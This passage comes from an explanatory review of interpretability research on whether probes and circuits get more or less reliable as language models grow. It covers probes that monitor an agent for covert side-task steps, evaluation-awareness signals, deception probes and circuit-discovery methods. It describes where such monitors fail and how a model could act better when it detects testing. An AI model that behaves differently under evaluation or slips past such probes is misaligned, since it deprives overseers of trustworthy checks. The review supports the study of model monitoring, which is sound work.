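The ninth model, Kimi K3, had no smaller version in the study, and its best probe caught about 65% of the steps. In both families, every probe did far worse on the smallest model than on the larger ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that AUROC rose with size for almost every probe, but at this strict threshold the best Qwen3.5 result levelled off after 27 billion parameters. Three of the probe designs caught fewer steps on the 397B model than on the 27B one. One fell by less than two percentage points, but another fell from about 75% to 22%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can rise even when a probe catches fewer steps at the low false-alarm rates a monitor would need.

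The smallest Qwen model is also a poor test of readability because it started the side task in only 66 of 206 episodes, compared with 349 of 350 for the largest Qwen model. Nemotron-3 Nano started the side task in 315 of about 350 episodes, so its low score is better evidence that probes have trouble reading small models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested reliability directly by repeating the measurement with three wordings of the added question. Wording changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2B Qwen model but by at most 0.06 on the larger Qwen models. In the Nemotron family, it mattered more for Nano (up to 0.16) and Super (up to 0.12) than for Ultra. Part of this improvement comes from AUROCs near 1 having less room to vary. Some larger models were still sensitive to wording. On BashArena, a second benchmark with longer episodes, rewording the question shifted one probe's AUROC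 on Kimi K3 by 0.12.

Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC for all four probes on each of the three largest models, though by 0.01 or less in ten of the 12 cases. By contrast, a few hundred labels took the probe on Qwen2.5-72B halfway to its floor on truth. The difference probably arises because the agent probes had to carry over from conversations to long episodes of tool use, so extra examples kept helping after accuracy on familiar text would have levelled off. The study varied the amount of data only on the largest models, so it does not test whether larger models also need fewer examples in this harder setting.

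## Why do some probe studies find no improvement with size?

Wu and Wei's probes made fewer errors on larger models in every task and family, but their test examples were built the same way as their training examples. Results are less consistent when the test text differs in kind from the training text. The clearest dispute concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's internal signal that someone is testing it. A model that detects a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use, so evaluators want to know whether the signal gets stronger with scale. Two studies measured the signal in almost the same way and reached opposite conclusions about this.

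### A power law and its counterexamples

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness rises with size as a power law, but it gave only a smoothed trend line and no exponent. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models and found no common trend.

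Both studies built their probes from the same 203 contrasting pairs. One question asks the model whether it knows it is undergoing an evaluation, and offers the answers A (yes) and B (no). At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for the evaluation side and for the deployment side, and used the difference as the probe's direction:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{eval}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{eval}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{deploy}} \rVert}$$

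The researchers then took 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some typical of evaluations and others typical of ordinary use. They scored each prompt by the average projection of its activations onto **v**, and used the AUROC at each model's best layer as that model's result.

The table gives Manek's results. Depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The last column shows how often the model classified the prompts correctly when Manek asked it directly, counting only parseable answers.

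| Model | AUROC at best layer | Depth of best layer | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
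| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. Gemma's drop of 0.17 is much too large to come from the choice of test prompts, and Qwen's drop between 3B and 7B probably is too. The AUROCs of the smallest and largest Qwen models are too close to tell apart.

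### Where the two studies differ

Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both studies tested, and neither found a rise with size in it. Chaudhary and colleagues left it out of their trend because they considered its pattern across layers anomalous and because earlier work had suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. Manek checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 60% of each of 50 test questions and comparing its continuation with the rest of the question. The continuations were about equally unlike the originals in all three families, so the models had probably not memorised this benchmark.

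Without Qwen, the evidence for the power law comes mostly from comparisons between model families, which also differ in architecture and training. Among the other models that Chaudhary and colleagues name, only Gemma 3 comes in more than two sizes, and they describe its 27B version as an outlier from the family's pattern across layers.

The studies also score probes differently. Chaudhary and colleagues use the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which gets the order mostly backwards, scores the same as one with 0.7. Manek reports the AUROC itself but warns against interpreting which side of 0.5 it falls on. The direction comes from activations at the answer token, while the test averages over all the tokens of a prompt, so the direction may not mean the same thing in both places.

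This mismatch makes the early peaks in large Qwen models suspicious. A depth of 0.021 in the 48-layer Qwen 14B is the first layer, and Manek records the residual stream before that layer's attention, when it contains only each token's own embedding. If the published layer numbers are right, the direction for Qwen 14B reflects only the answer letters, such as A and B, and carries no information about evaluation. Yet it separates the test prompts with an AUROC of 0.754, so the two groups of prompts must differ in which tokens they contain. A difference in wording or format explains this peak better than Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly and therefore make it readable earlier.

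*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the role of format directly by training probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell benchmark questions from chat messages, then rewriting chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probes labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Making the tone formal without changing the structure had almost no effect.

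When the training data included both formats for both classes, only 7.2% of the rewritten messages were wrongly flagged. The new probes also recognised all the free-form evaluation prompts, which the original probes had missed. But those prompts were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so the new probes may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than evaluation. The study covered only one model, so it does not show whether probes on larger models depend less on format.

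Manek's results are enough to reject a power law that holds in every model family, at least for this measurement. They don't show that larger models are worse at recognising tests. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models, asked directly, separated evaluation transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. The best layer shifted on one benchmark in two families, and the format problem makes that shift hard to interpret.

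### Wider activations can fit meaningless labels

A linear probe on a wider model has more weights, so it can fit its training labels better even when the labels are random. Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, shows by how much. Suppose *n* points in *d* dimensions are in general position, meaning that they have no coincidental alignments. If each point gets a random label, the chance that some linear probe separates the two groups perfectly is

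$$P(n,d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

This is also the chance of getting at most *d* heads in *n* − 1 coin tosses. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 dimensions, so with 2,000 examples this is the chance of getting at most 896 heads in 1,999 tosses, or about two in a million. A perfect score on the training examples would therefore be impressive in that model. It would be meaningless in the largest model, which has 8,192 dimensions, because a perfect fit is certain with that many.

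Testing on new examples exposes a probe that has only memorised random labels, because it will score about 0.5. But if the same words appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise each word's label and still do well. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this memorisation. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives every word a random tag, which stays the same in training and testing. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them.

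A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose real-task accuracy rises from 95% in a small model to 97% in a large one, while control accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. Selectivity then falls from 35 points to 7, so the large model's higher accuracy is weaker evidence that it represents parts of speech.

Both studies of evaluation awareness built the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, so memorisation can't explain why their results disagree. Memorisation is a bigger risk in Wu and Wei's study, because the all-layer probe on the largest model almost certainly has enough weights to fit a million random labels. Testing on held-out relations guards against this in the truth and sycophancy tasks. For jailbreaks, Wu and Wei held out the requests but reused the same 261 wrappers, so the results are weaker evidence about new styles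 of jailbreak.

Held-out tests also miss shortcuts that work in both the training and the test data. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checks for these by training a classifier on the text alone and using its score as a floor. If the floor is *f*, a probe with score *R* closes (*R* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

In an earlier study, probes for the locations of places in New York City explained 22% of the variance in Llama-2-7B and 36% in Llama-2-70B. Garg's classifier explained 33% from short letter sequences in the names, so the larger model may just make better use of borough names and street numbers. The improvement with size is more convincing for the dates of news headlines, where the probe closed 21% of the gap in the 7B model and 54% in the 70B model.

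### Choosing the best of many layers

Larger models usually have more layers, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. With $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative test examples, the AUROC of a probe with no signal has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

For 200 of each, σ is 0.029. On average, the best of *L* such scores exceeds 0.5 by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln L}$, however strongly the layers are correlated. This limit is 0.073 for 24 layers and 0.086 for 80. If the layers were independent, the average excess would be about 0.056 for 24 layers and 0.070 for 80, a difference of only 0.014. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations, which makes the excess even smaller.

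Choosing the best-scoring layer can't explain the fall in Gemma 2, because the 27B model has 46 layers to choose from and the 2B model has 26, which should slightly favour the larger model. It does, though, weaken the evidence that the 27B probe found any signal. A single layer with no signal would match the 27B probe's AUROC of 0.586 about 0.14% of the time, but the best of 46 such layers could do so up to 7% of the time.

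The position of the best layer is even less certain than its score. If an early and a late layer have nearly the same AUROC, a different sample of prompts could move the peak from one to the other. Manek reports one peak per model, so some of the shifts could be noise. Repeating the search on resampled prompts would show which shifts are stable.

Researchers can avoid inflated scores by choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring its AUROC on another. Wu and Wei also chose the layer for their last-token probe from a fixed set of relative depths, five in most families, so larger models did not have more candidate layers.

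The same problem arises when researchers choose among probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B with many prompts and tested them on ten datasets. The probe they selected using separate validation examples had an average AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Some of that gain is real, because different prompts suit different kinds of deception. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

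### Do probes for truth and deception transfer to new domains?

Some probes transfer very well, even in small models. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly on the others. This test kept the same format across subjects, so it was easier than testing on a different kind of lie.

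*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes across different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies and what the study calls "expectation-inverted" lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the five types, so it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. The pattern was similar in Llama-8B, so using a much larger model did not solve the problem. Training one probe on all the domains together solved it, and that probe scored high on every dataset.

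Garg's comparison of published truth probes on two sizes of Llama-2 also shows how much the training data matters. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text alone | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
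| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes transferred almost perfectly at both sizes when the training set included both a type of statement and its opposite. With only one of the two, transfer was poor or unreliable, and the larger model did much better in one case and much worse in the other. A probe trained only on plain statements about cities may learn which cities go with which countries, which gives the wrong answer when a statement contains "not".

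*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar benefit from varied training data. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. In Qwen2, the AUROC rose from 0.532 in the 1.5B model to 0.660 in the 7B model. Training on several datasets raised the 1.5B model's score to 0.848, well above the 7B model's score with TruthfulQA alone. The added datasets helped much less in GPT-2, where the largest version tested reached only 0.561. According to the study, its models differ in type as well as size, so the gap between GPT-2 and newer models isn't necessarily an effect of scale. The agent probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which also had to transfer to a new setting, are stronger evidence that size can help.

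Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the training prompt mattered more for deception probes than anything else they varied. The model is instructed to be honest or deceptive, then given the same factual sentence either way, and the probe learns to tell which instruction came first. With the standard wording, AUROCs ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave a truthful answer about a software fault. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with a prompt about overt lies did not.

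Across 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, training facts and token choices, the prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B. The same analysis on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0%. The prompt's share of the variance was therefore about the same in the larger model, though the total variance could have been smaller there.

Restricting a probe to fewer directions may also improve transfer. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as various honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor. They found the three main directions along which the characters' activations differed, and trained new probes on each activation's coordinates along those directions instead of the full activation. They did the same for sycophancy. The new probes transferred better between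 most pairs of datasets, though some became less accurate on the dataset they were trained on. The training sets had only 84 to 599 examples, so by Cover's theorem a probe on the full 3,072-dimensional activation could have fitted any labels. The findings held in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the researchers did not test whether the benefit changes with size.

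## Are circuits found in larger models less reproducible?

Early work suggested that circuits carry over from small models to larger ones. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, to study how it handles multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked circuits during the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". According to Makou and colleagues' summary of the 2024 study, individual components changed, but the algorithm stayed stable during training and across model sizes.

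The 2024 study compared whole attention heads. Later studies map the individual connections between components and repeat the search to see which connections reappear. Fewer reappear in larger models, although the resulting circuits often work equally well.

### How ACDC and EAP-IG choose edges

Makou and colleagues used *automatic circuit discovery* (ACDC), which starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time:

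1. Run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Starting at the output and working back towards the input, take an edge and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full model's output.
4. If that distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

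The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. For a circuit *C* and an edge *e*, the rule for removal is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\Vert\,p_{C\setminus\{e\}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\Vert\,p_{C}\big) < \tau$$

ACDC leaves removed edges corrupted, so each test depends on the removals before it. Suppose two routes carry the same information and either one is enough for the task. If ACDC removes the first, the second becomes essential and stays. When the effect of removing the first is close to the removal threshold τ, a slightly different sample of prompts can change which route ACDC keeps.

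*Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) instead uses gradients to score all the edges together. It moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *K* small steps. At each step, it computes how sensitive the task score *M* is to the activation *a* that an edge carries. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write the score for one entry of the activation as

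$$I_{\text{IG}} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_{k}$$

This is the total change in the activation multiplied by the average gradient. The edge's score is the sum of the entries. Researchers then select edges as they do with exact patching, ignoring the score's sign.

Either method gives a circuit whose faithfulness researchers can then test. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

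$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one, *G* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted. If the preference is 3.0 in the full model, −1.0 with every edge corrupted and 2.2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. Makou and colleagues report KL divergence and the circuit's accuracy on the task instead of faithfulness.

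### Seventy-five circuits from five Pythia models

Makou and colleagues chose a copying task that doesn't require knowing what the words mean. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should then produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random ones.

Makou and colleagues ran the task under five conditions. Four used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth mixed all four bands. For each condition they extracted three circuits, each from newly drawn words and prompts, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the study's figures and were not reported in the study.

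| Model | Edges in graph | Share kept | Overlap between repeats | Overlap by chance | Multiple of chance | Chance-corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.183 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.066 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.022 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.048 | 10 | 0.45 |
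| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.014 | 27 | 0.38 |

The Jaccard overlap between repeats of the same condition fell from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. For two circuits of equal size, this means that the share of edges in one that also appear in the other fell from about 89% to about 56%. The share of edges common to all five conditions fell further, from 65.5% to 15.4%.

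Pythia-1B is an exception to the trend toward less overlap in larger models, since its circuits overlap slightly more than those of the smaller Pythia-410M. It has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, so its graph has only an eighth as many edges. The number of edges may therefore matter as much as the number of parameters. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have graphs of the same size, and overlap is lower in Pythia-1.4B. But the threshold for Pythia-1.4B was two and a half times as high, which left smaller and less faithful circuits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size either.

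### How much of the overlap is chance?

If two circuits each keep a random share *p* of a model's edges, they have *p*² of the edges in common and together cover 2*p* − *p*². The expected overlap is therefore

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The overlap is 0.18 for Pythia-70M and 0.014 for Pythia-1.4B. But it rises with size from about 4 to 27 times the level expected by chance, so the direction of the trend depends on whether the overlap is compared with chance.

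The multiple has a ceiling, though, and the ceiling is much lower in the small model. Two identical circuits would overlap only 5.5 times as much as chance in Pythia-70M, but about 70 times as much in Pythia-1.4B. The chance-corrected column of the table avoids this problem. For an observed overlap *J* and a chance overlap *c*, it gives

$$\frac{J-c}{1-c}$$

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical circuits. It falls from 0.75 to 0.38. The multiple of chance is good evidence that ACDC finds real structure at every size. Someone who wants to know whether a particular connection will come back in the next extraction needs the share that recurs, and that share falls.

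Makou and colleagues' results on a second task support this reading. They repeated the extractions for subject–verb agreement, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The circuits were very sparse even in Pythia-70M, where they kept about 30 of the 1,324 edges, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01 or less in every model. The overlap between repeats was still 0.91 in Pythia-70M and 0.59 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-1B was again an exception to the decline with size. Its overlap was 0.78, higher than Pythia-410M's, as in the first task, and this time also higher than Pythia-160M's.

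Both tasks used only three extractions per condition. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

### Different edges that do the same work

The low overlap would matter most if each extraction had found a different mechanism. To test this, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on prompts from another extraction of the same condition. In every model, circuits were on average between 99.0% and 101.7% as accurate on these prompts as on their own, including in Pythia-1.4B, where only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three extractions.

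The circuits for rare and common words were also largely interchangeable. Some edges appeared in only one condition, but adding them to the edges shared by all conditions raised accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. In models above 70 million parameters, replacing the residual stream for a rare-word prompt with the one for a common-word prompt made the model give the common-word prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

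On their own, the edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundant routes can produce this pattern. If some extractions keep one route and others keep its substitute, neither route is common to all of them.

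To check that these tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 across extractions, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

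Larger networks probably contain more circuits that work equally well. Makou and colleagues cite an earlier study that listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logic problems and found that the number grew steeply with network size. Their own evidence shows that the circuit search is unstable and that several subgraphs can do the same job, but not whether the intact model runs several redundant pathways at once.

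The roles of the attention heads are more stable than the edges. Copying depends on heads that attend to the previous token and on *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. In the larger models, both kinds were concentrated among the edges common to all conditions, and in Pythia-1B every head the researchers labelled as an induction head appeared in those shared edges. This fits the 2024 finding of a stable algorithm, but the later work adds that a stable algorithm does not make the circuit's edges reproducible.

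A practical remedy is to combine repeated extractions by majority vote, which raised circuit accuracy by about five percentage points. But the whole set of extractions took about 736 GPU-hours for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so repeating ACDC on a much larger model would take a lot of compute.

### Source-level tests flatter circuits in larger models

An *edge-level* test keeps only the connections the search selected and corrupts all the others. A *source-level* test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes one of them, a source-level test leaves all 100 intact. Most circuit studies, including the 2024 Pythia study, test at the component level.

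Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all conditions at both the edge level and the source level. Depending on the model, accuracy was 0.12–0.62 at the edge level and 0.51–0.99 at the source level. The gap between the two was 0.22 in Pythia-70M and 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. A source-level study could therefore report nearly complete circuits at every model size while the selected edges explained less and less of the behaviour.

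### Gradient scores may fit larger models less well

On the copying task, EAP-IG worked worse as models grew. Its circuits, when given as many edges as ACDC's, reached an accuracy of 0.24 in Pythia-70M and 0.02 in Pythia-1.4B, where ACDC's reached 0.88. EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the full model's performance in the smallest model, and five times as many in the largest. One reason is that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the top edges may not form connected paths. This weakness may not extend to other tasks, since EAP-IG had the best average result on MIB, a public benchmark for circuit discovery.

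Part of the instability also comes from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Suppose an activation rises by 0.2 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 5, and by 0.8 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The true effect is 0.2 × 5 = 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by the average gradient of 2.5 and gets 2.5. Wu and colleagues' alternative, *conductance-based edge attribution patching* (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change over its own step:

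$$I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_{k}\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

This gives the correct answer of 1. They prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, like the residual stream, this score always ranks the branches by their true effects, while the EAP-IG score sometimes doesn't.

To measure *resampling variance*, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They tested a small and a large model from each of two families (GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B). Across three tasks, circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG in all four models, and often more. The two methods were about equally faithful overall, so CEAP's stability did not come from always choosing the same irrelevant edges. The experiment compares scoring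 methods within each model and does not establish whether resampling variance grows with size. It does show that a better scoring method can make circuits more reproducible, even in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

### Does Llama give less stable circuits than GPT-2?

Méloux and colleagues report that stability degrades noticeably in larger models. They compared GPT-2 small with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about ten times as many parameters. The table shows the average overlap between EAP-IG circuits, with the circuits' error in brackets. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

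| Task | Prompts in each repeat | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Resampled from one dataset | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) |
| IOI | Newly generated | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.86 (0.15) |
| IOI | Paraphrased | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Subject–verb agreement | Resampled from one dataset | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) |
| Subject–verb agreement | Newly generated | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.77) |

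The two models' overlaps differ most where Llama's circuits disagree with Llama itself on most prompts. Such circuits don't explain the task, so we can learn little from their instability about how Llama performs it. On IOI, when Llama's circuits matched Llama on about 85% of prompts, the two models' overlaps were almost equal.

Circuit size may also contribute. In the instruction-tuned Llama, IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings. Swapping one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75, while swapping one in a circuit of 100 lowers it to 0.98. The comparison also crosses model families, so it is weaker evidence about model size than the Pythia results.

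Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Even GPT-2 small's IOI circuit does not meet this threshold.

### When a good circuit gets a terrible score

Faithfulness can also vary widely between prompts. Wu and colleagues measure *unfaithfulness*, the distance of faithfulness from 1. In GPT-2 small, one subject–verb prompt had an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most others with the same template were close to 0. This happened even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt.

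The main cause is division by a small number. Suppose that switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the full model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06. Faithfulness is then 6 and unfaithfulness is 5, although the two changes differ by only 0.05. On another prompt, the changes might be 0.50 and 0.40. Unfaithfulness is then only 0.2, although the changes differ by 0.10. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in both small models they examined, and consider most of this *sample-wise variance* harmless.

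The problem could still distort a comparison between model sizes. A weak model that barely distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one will have small denominators on many prompts, which alone could make its circuits look worse. Wu and colleagues recommend summing the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives these prompts less weight.

### Circuits that depend on the wording

Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits when they changed the words in a fixed template, but circuits are often not interchangeable across templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits clustered by template in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. The researchers found the same dependence on template wording in models trained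 to have mostly zero weights.

In one case, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was applied to "The teachers the parent". The full model favoured the correct verb form for the second prompt by 0.12, but with the first prompt's circuit it favoured the wrong form by 0.22. The circuits for the two prompts had an overlap of 0.13.

This seems to conflict with the overlap of almost 0.9 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased IOI prompts. But they built their circuits from scores averaged over a whole dataset, which can hide differences between individual prompts. Rai and colleagues showed how much averaging can hide by extracting one circuit from an equal mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit extracted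 from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one extracted from the box questions alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful without representing a single mechanism.

They also tested whether one task can involve several mechanisms, using 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the same Llama model. The variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit from one stayed faithful on the other, allowing for noise in the test set. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

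A circuit may fail to recur because the search found a different set of edges that performs the same function, or because the new prompts use a different mechanism. Edge overlap alone distinguishes these cases poorly, and running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.385 but transferred almost perfectly.

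Rai and colleagues tested all three models on the same ten pairs of variants, seven from IOI and three from a copying task. Circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs in GPT-2 small, four in the Llama model and five in the Qwen model. The Llama and Qwen models have about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so circuits can depend on wording in larger models too. Ten pairs and three models from different families are too few to establish a trend, but the results show no sign that this dependence gets worse with size.

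## Can training make internals easier to measure as models grow?

Developers did not train the models discussed so far to have internals that are easy to measure, but two groups have tried this with other models. OpenAI trained transformers with very few connections so that their circuits would be small. The company Guide Labs trained models to make predictions through a fixed list of named concepts. Both report that larger versions are easier to interpret, but they measured different things and scaled up different quantities.

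### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every dimension of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while holding most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number kept as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

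They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Their circuits are much finer than those in most studies, because each node is a single neuron or channel and each edge is a single nonzero weight. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target while all other nodes were fixed at their average activations.

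The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with a similar pretraining loss. Part of this difference comes from how the study counts edges. The search removes nodes rather than individual weights, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between its remaining nodes, and each of those weights counts as an edge.

Some of the circuits were simple enough to understand completely. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense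 models of similar capability. Correct predictions like this are stronger evidence that a circuit describes the model than the circuit's small size is.

With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, wider models were more capable and had smaller circuits. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections on average, and the connections can be arranged in more ways. But the weights added this way are mostly zeros, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

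Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability, and the researchers don't expect them to ever match frontier models. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same circuit patterns in larger dense models.

They also tried connecting a sparse model to a dense one by training maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply that change to a four-layer dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

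### Can a small circuit be misleading?

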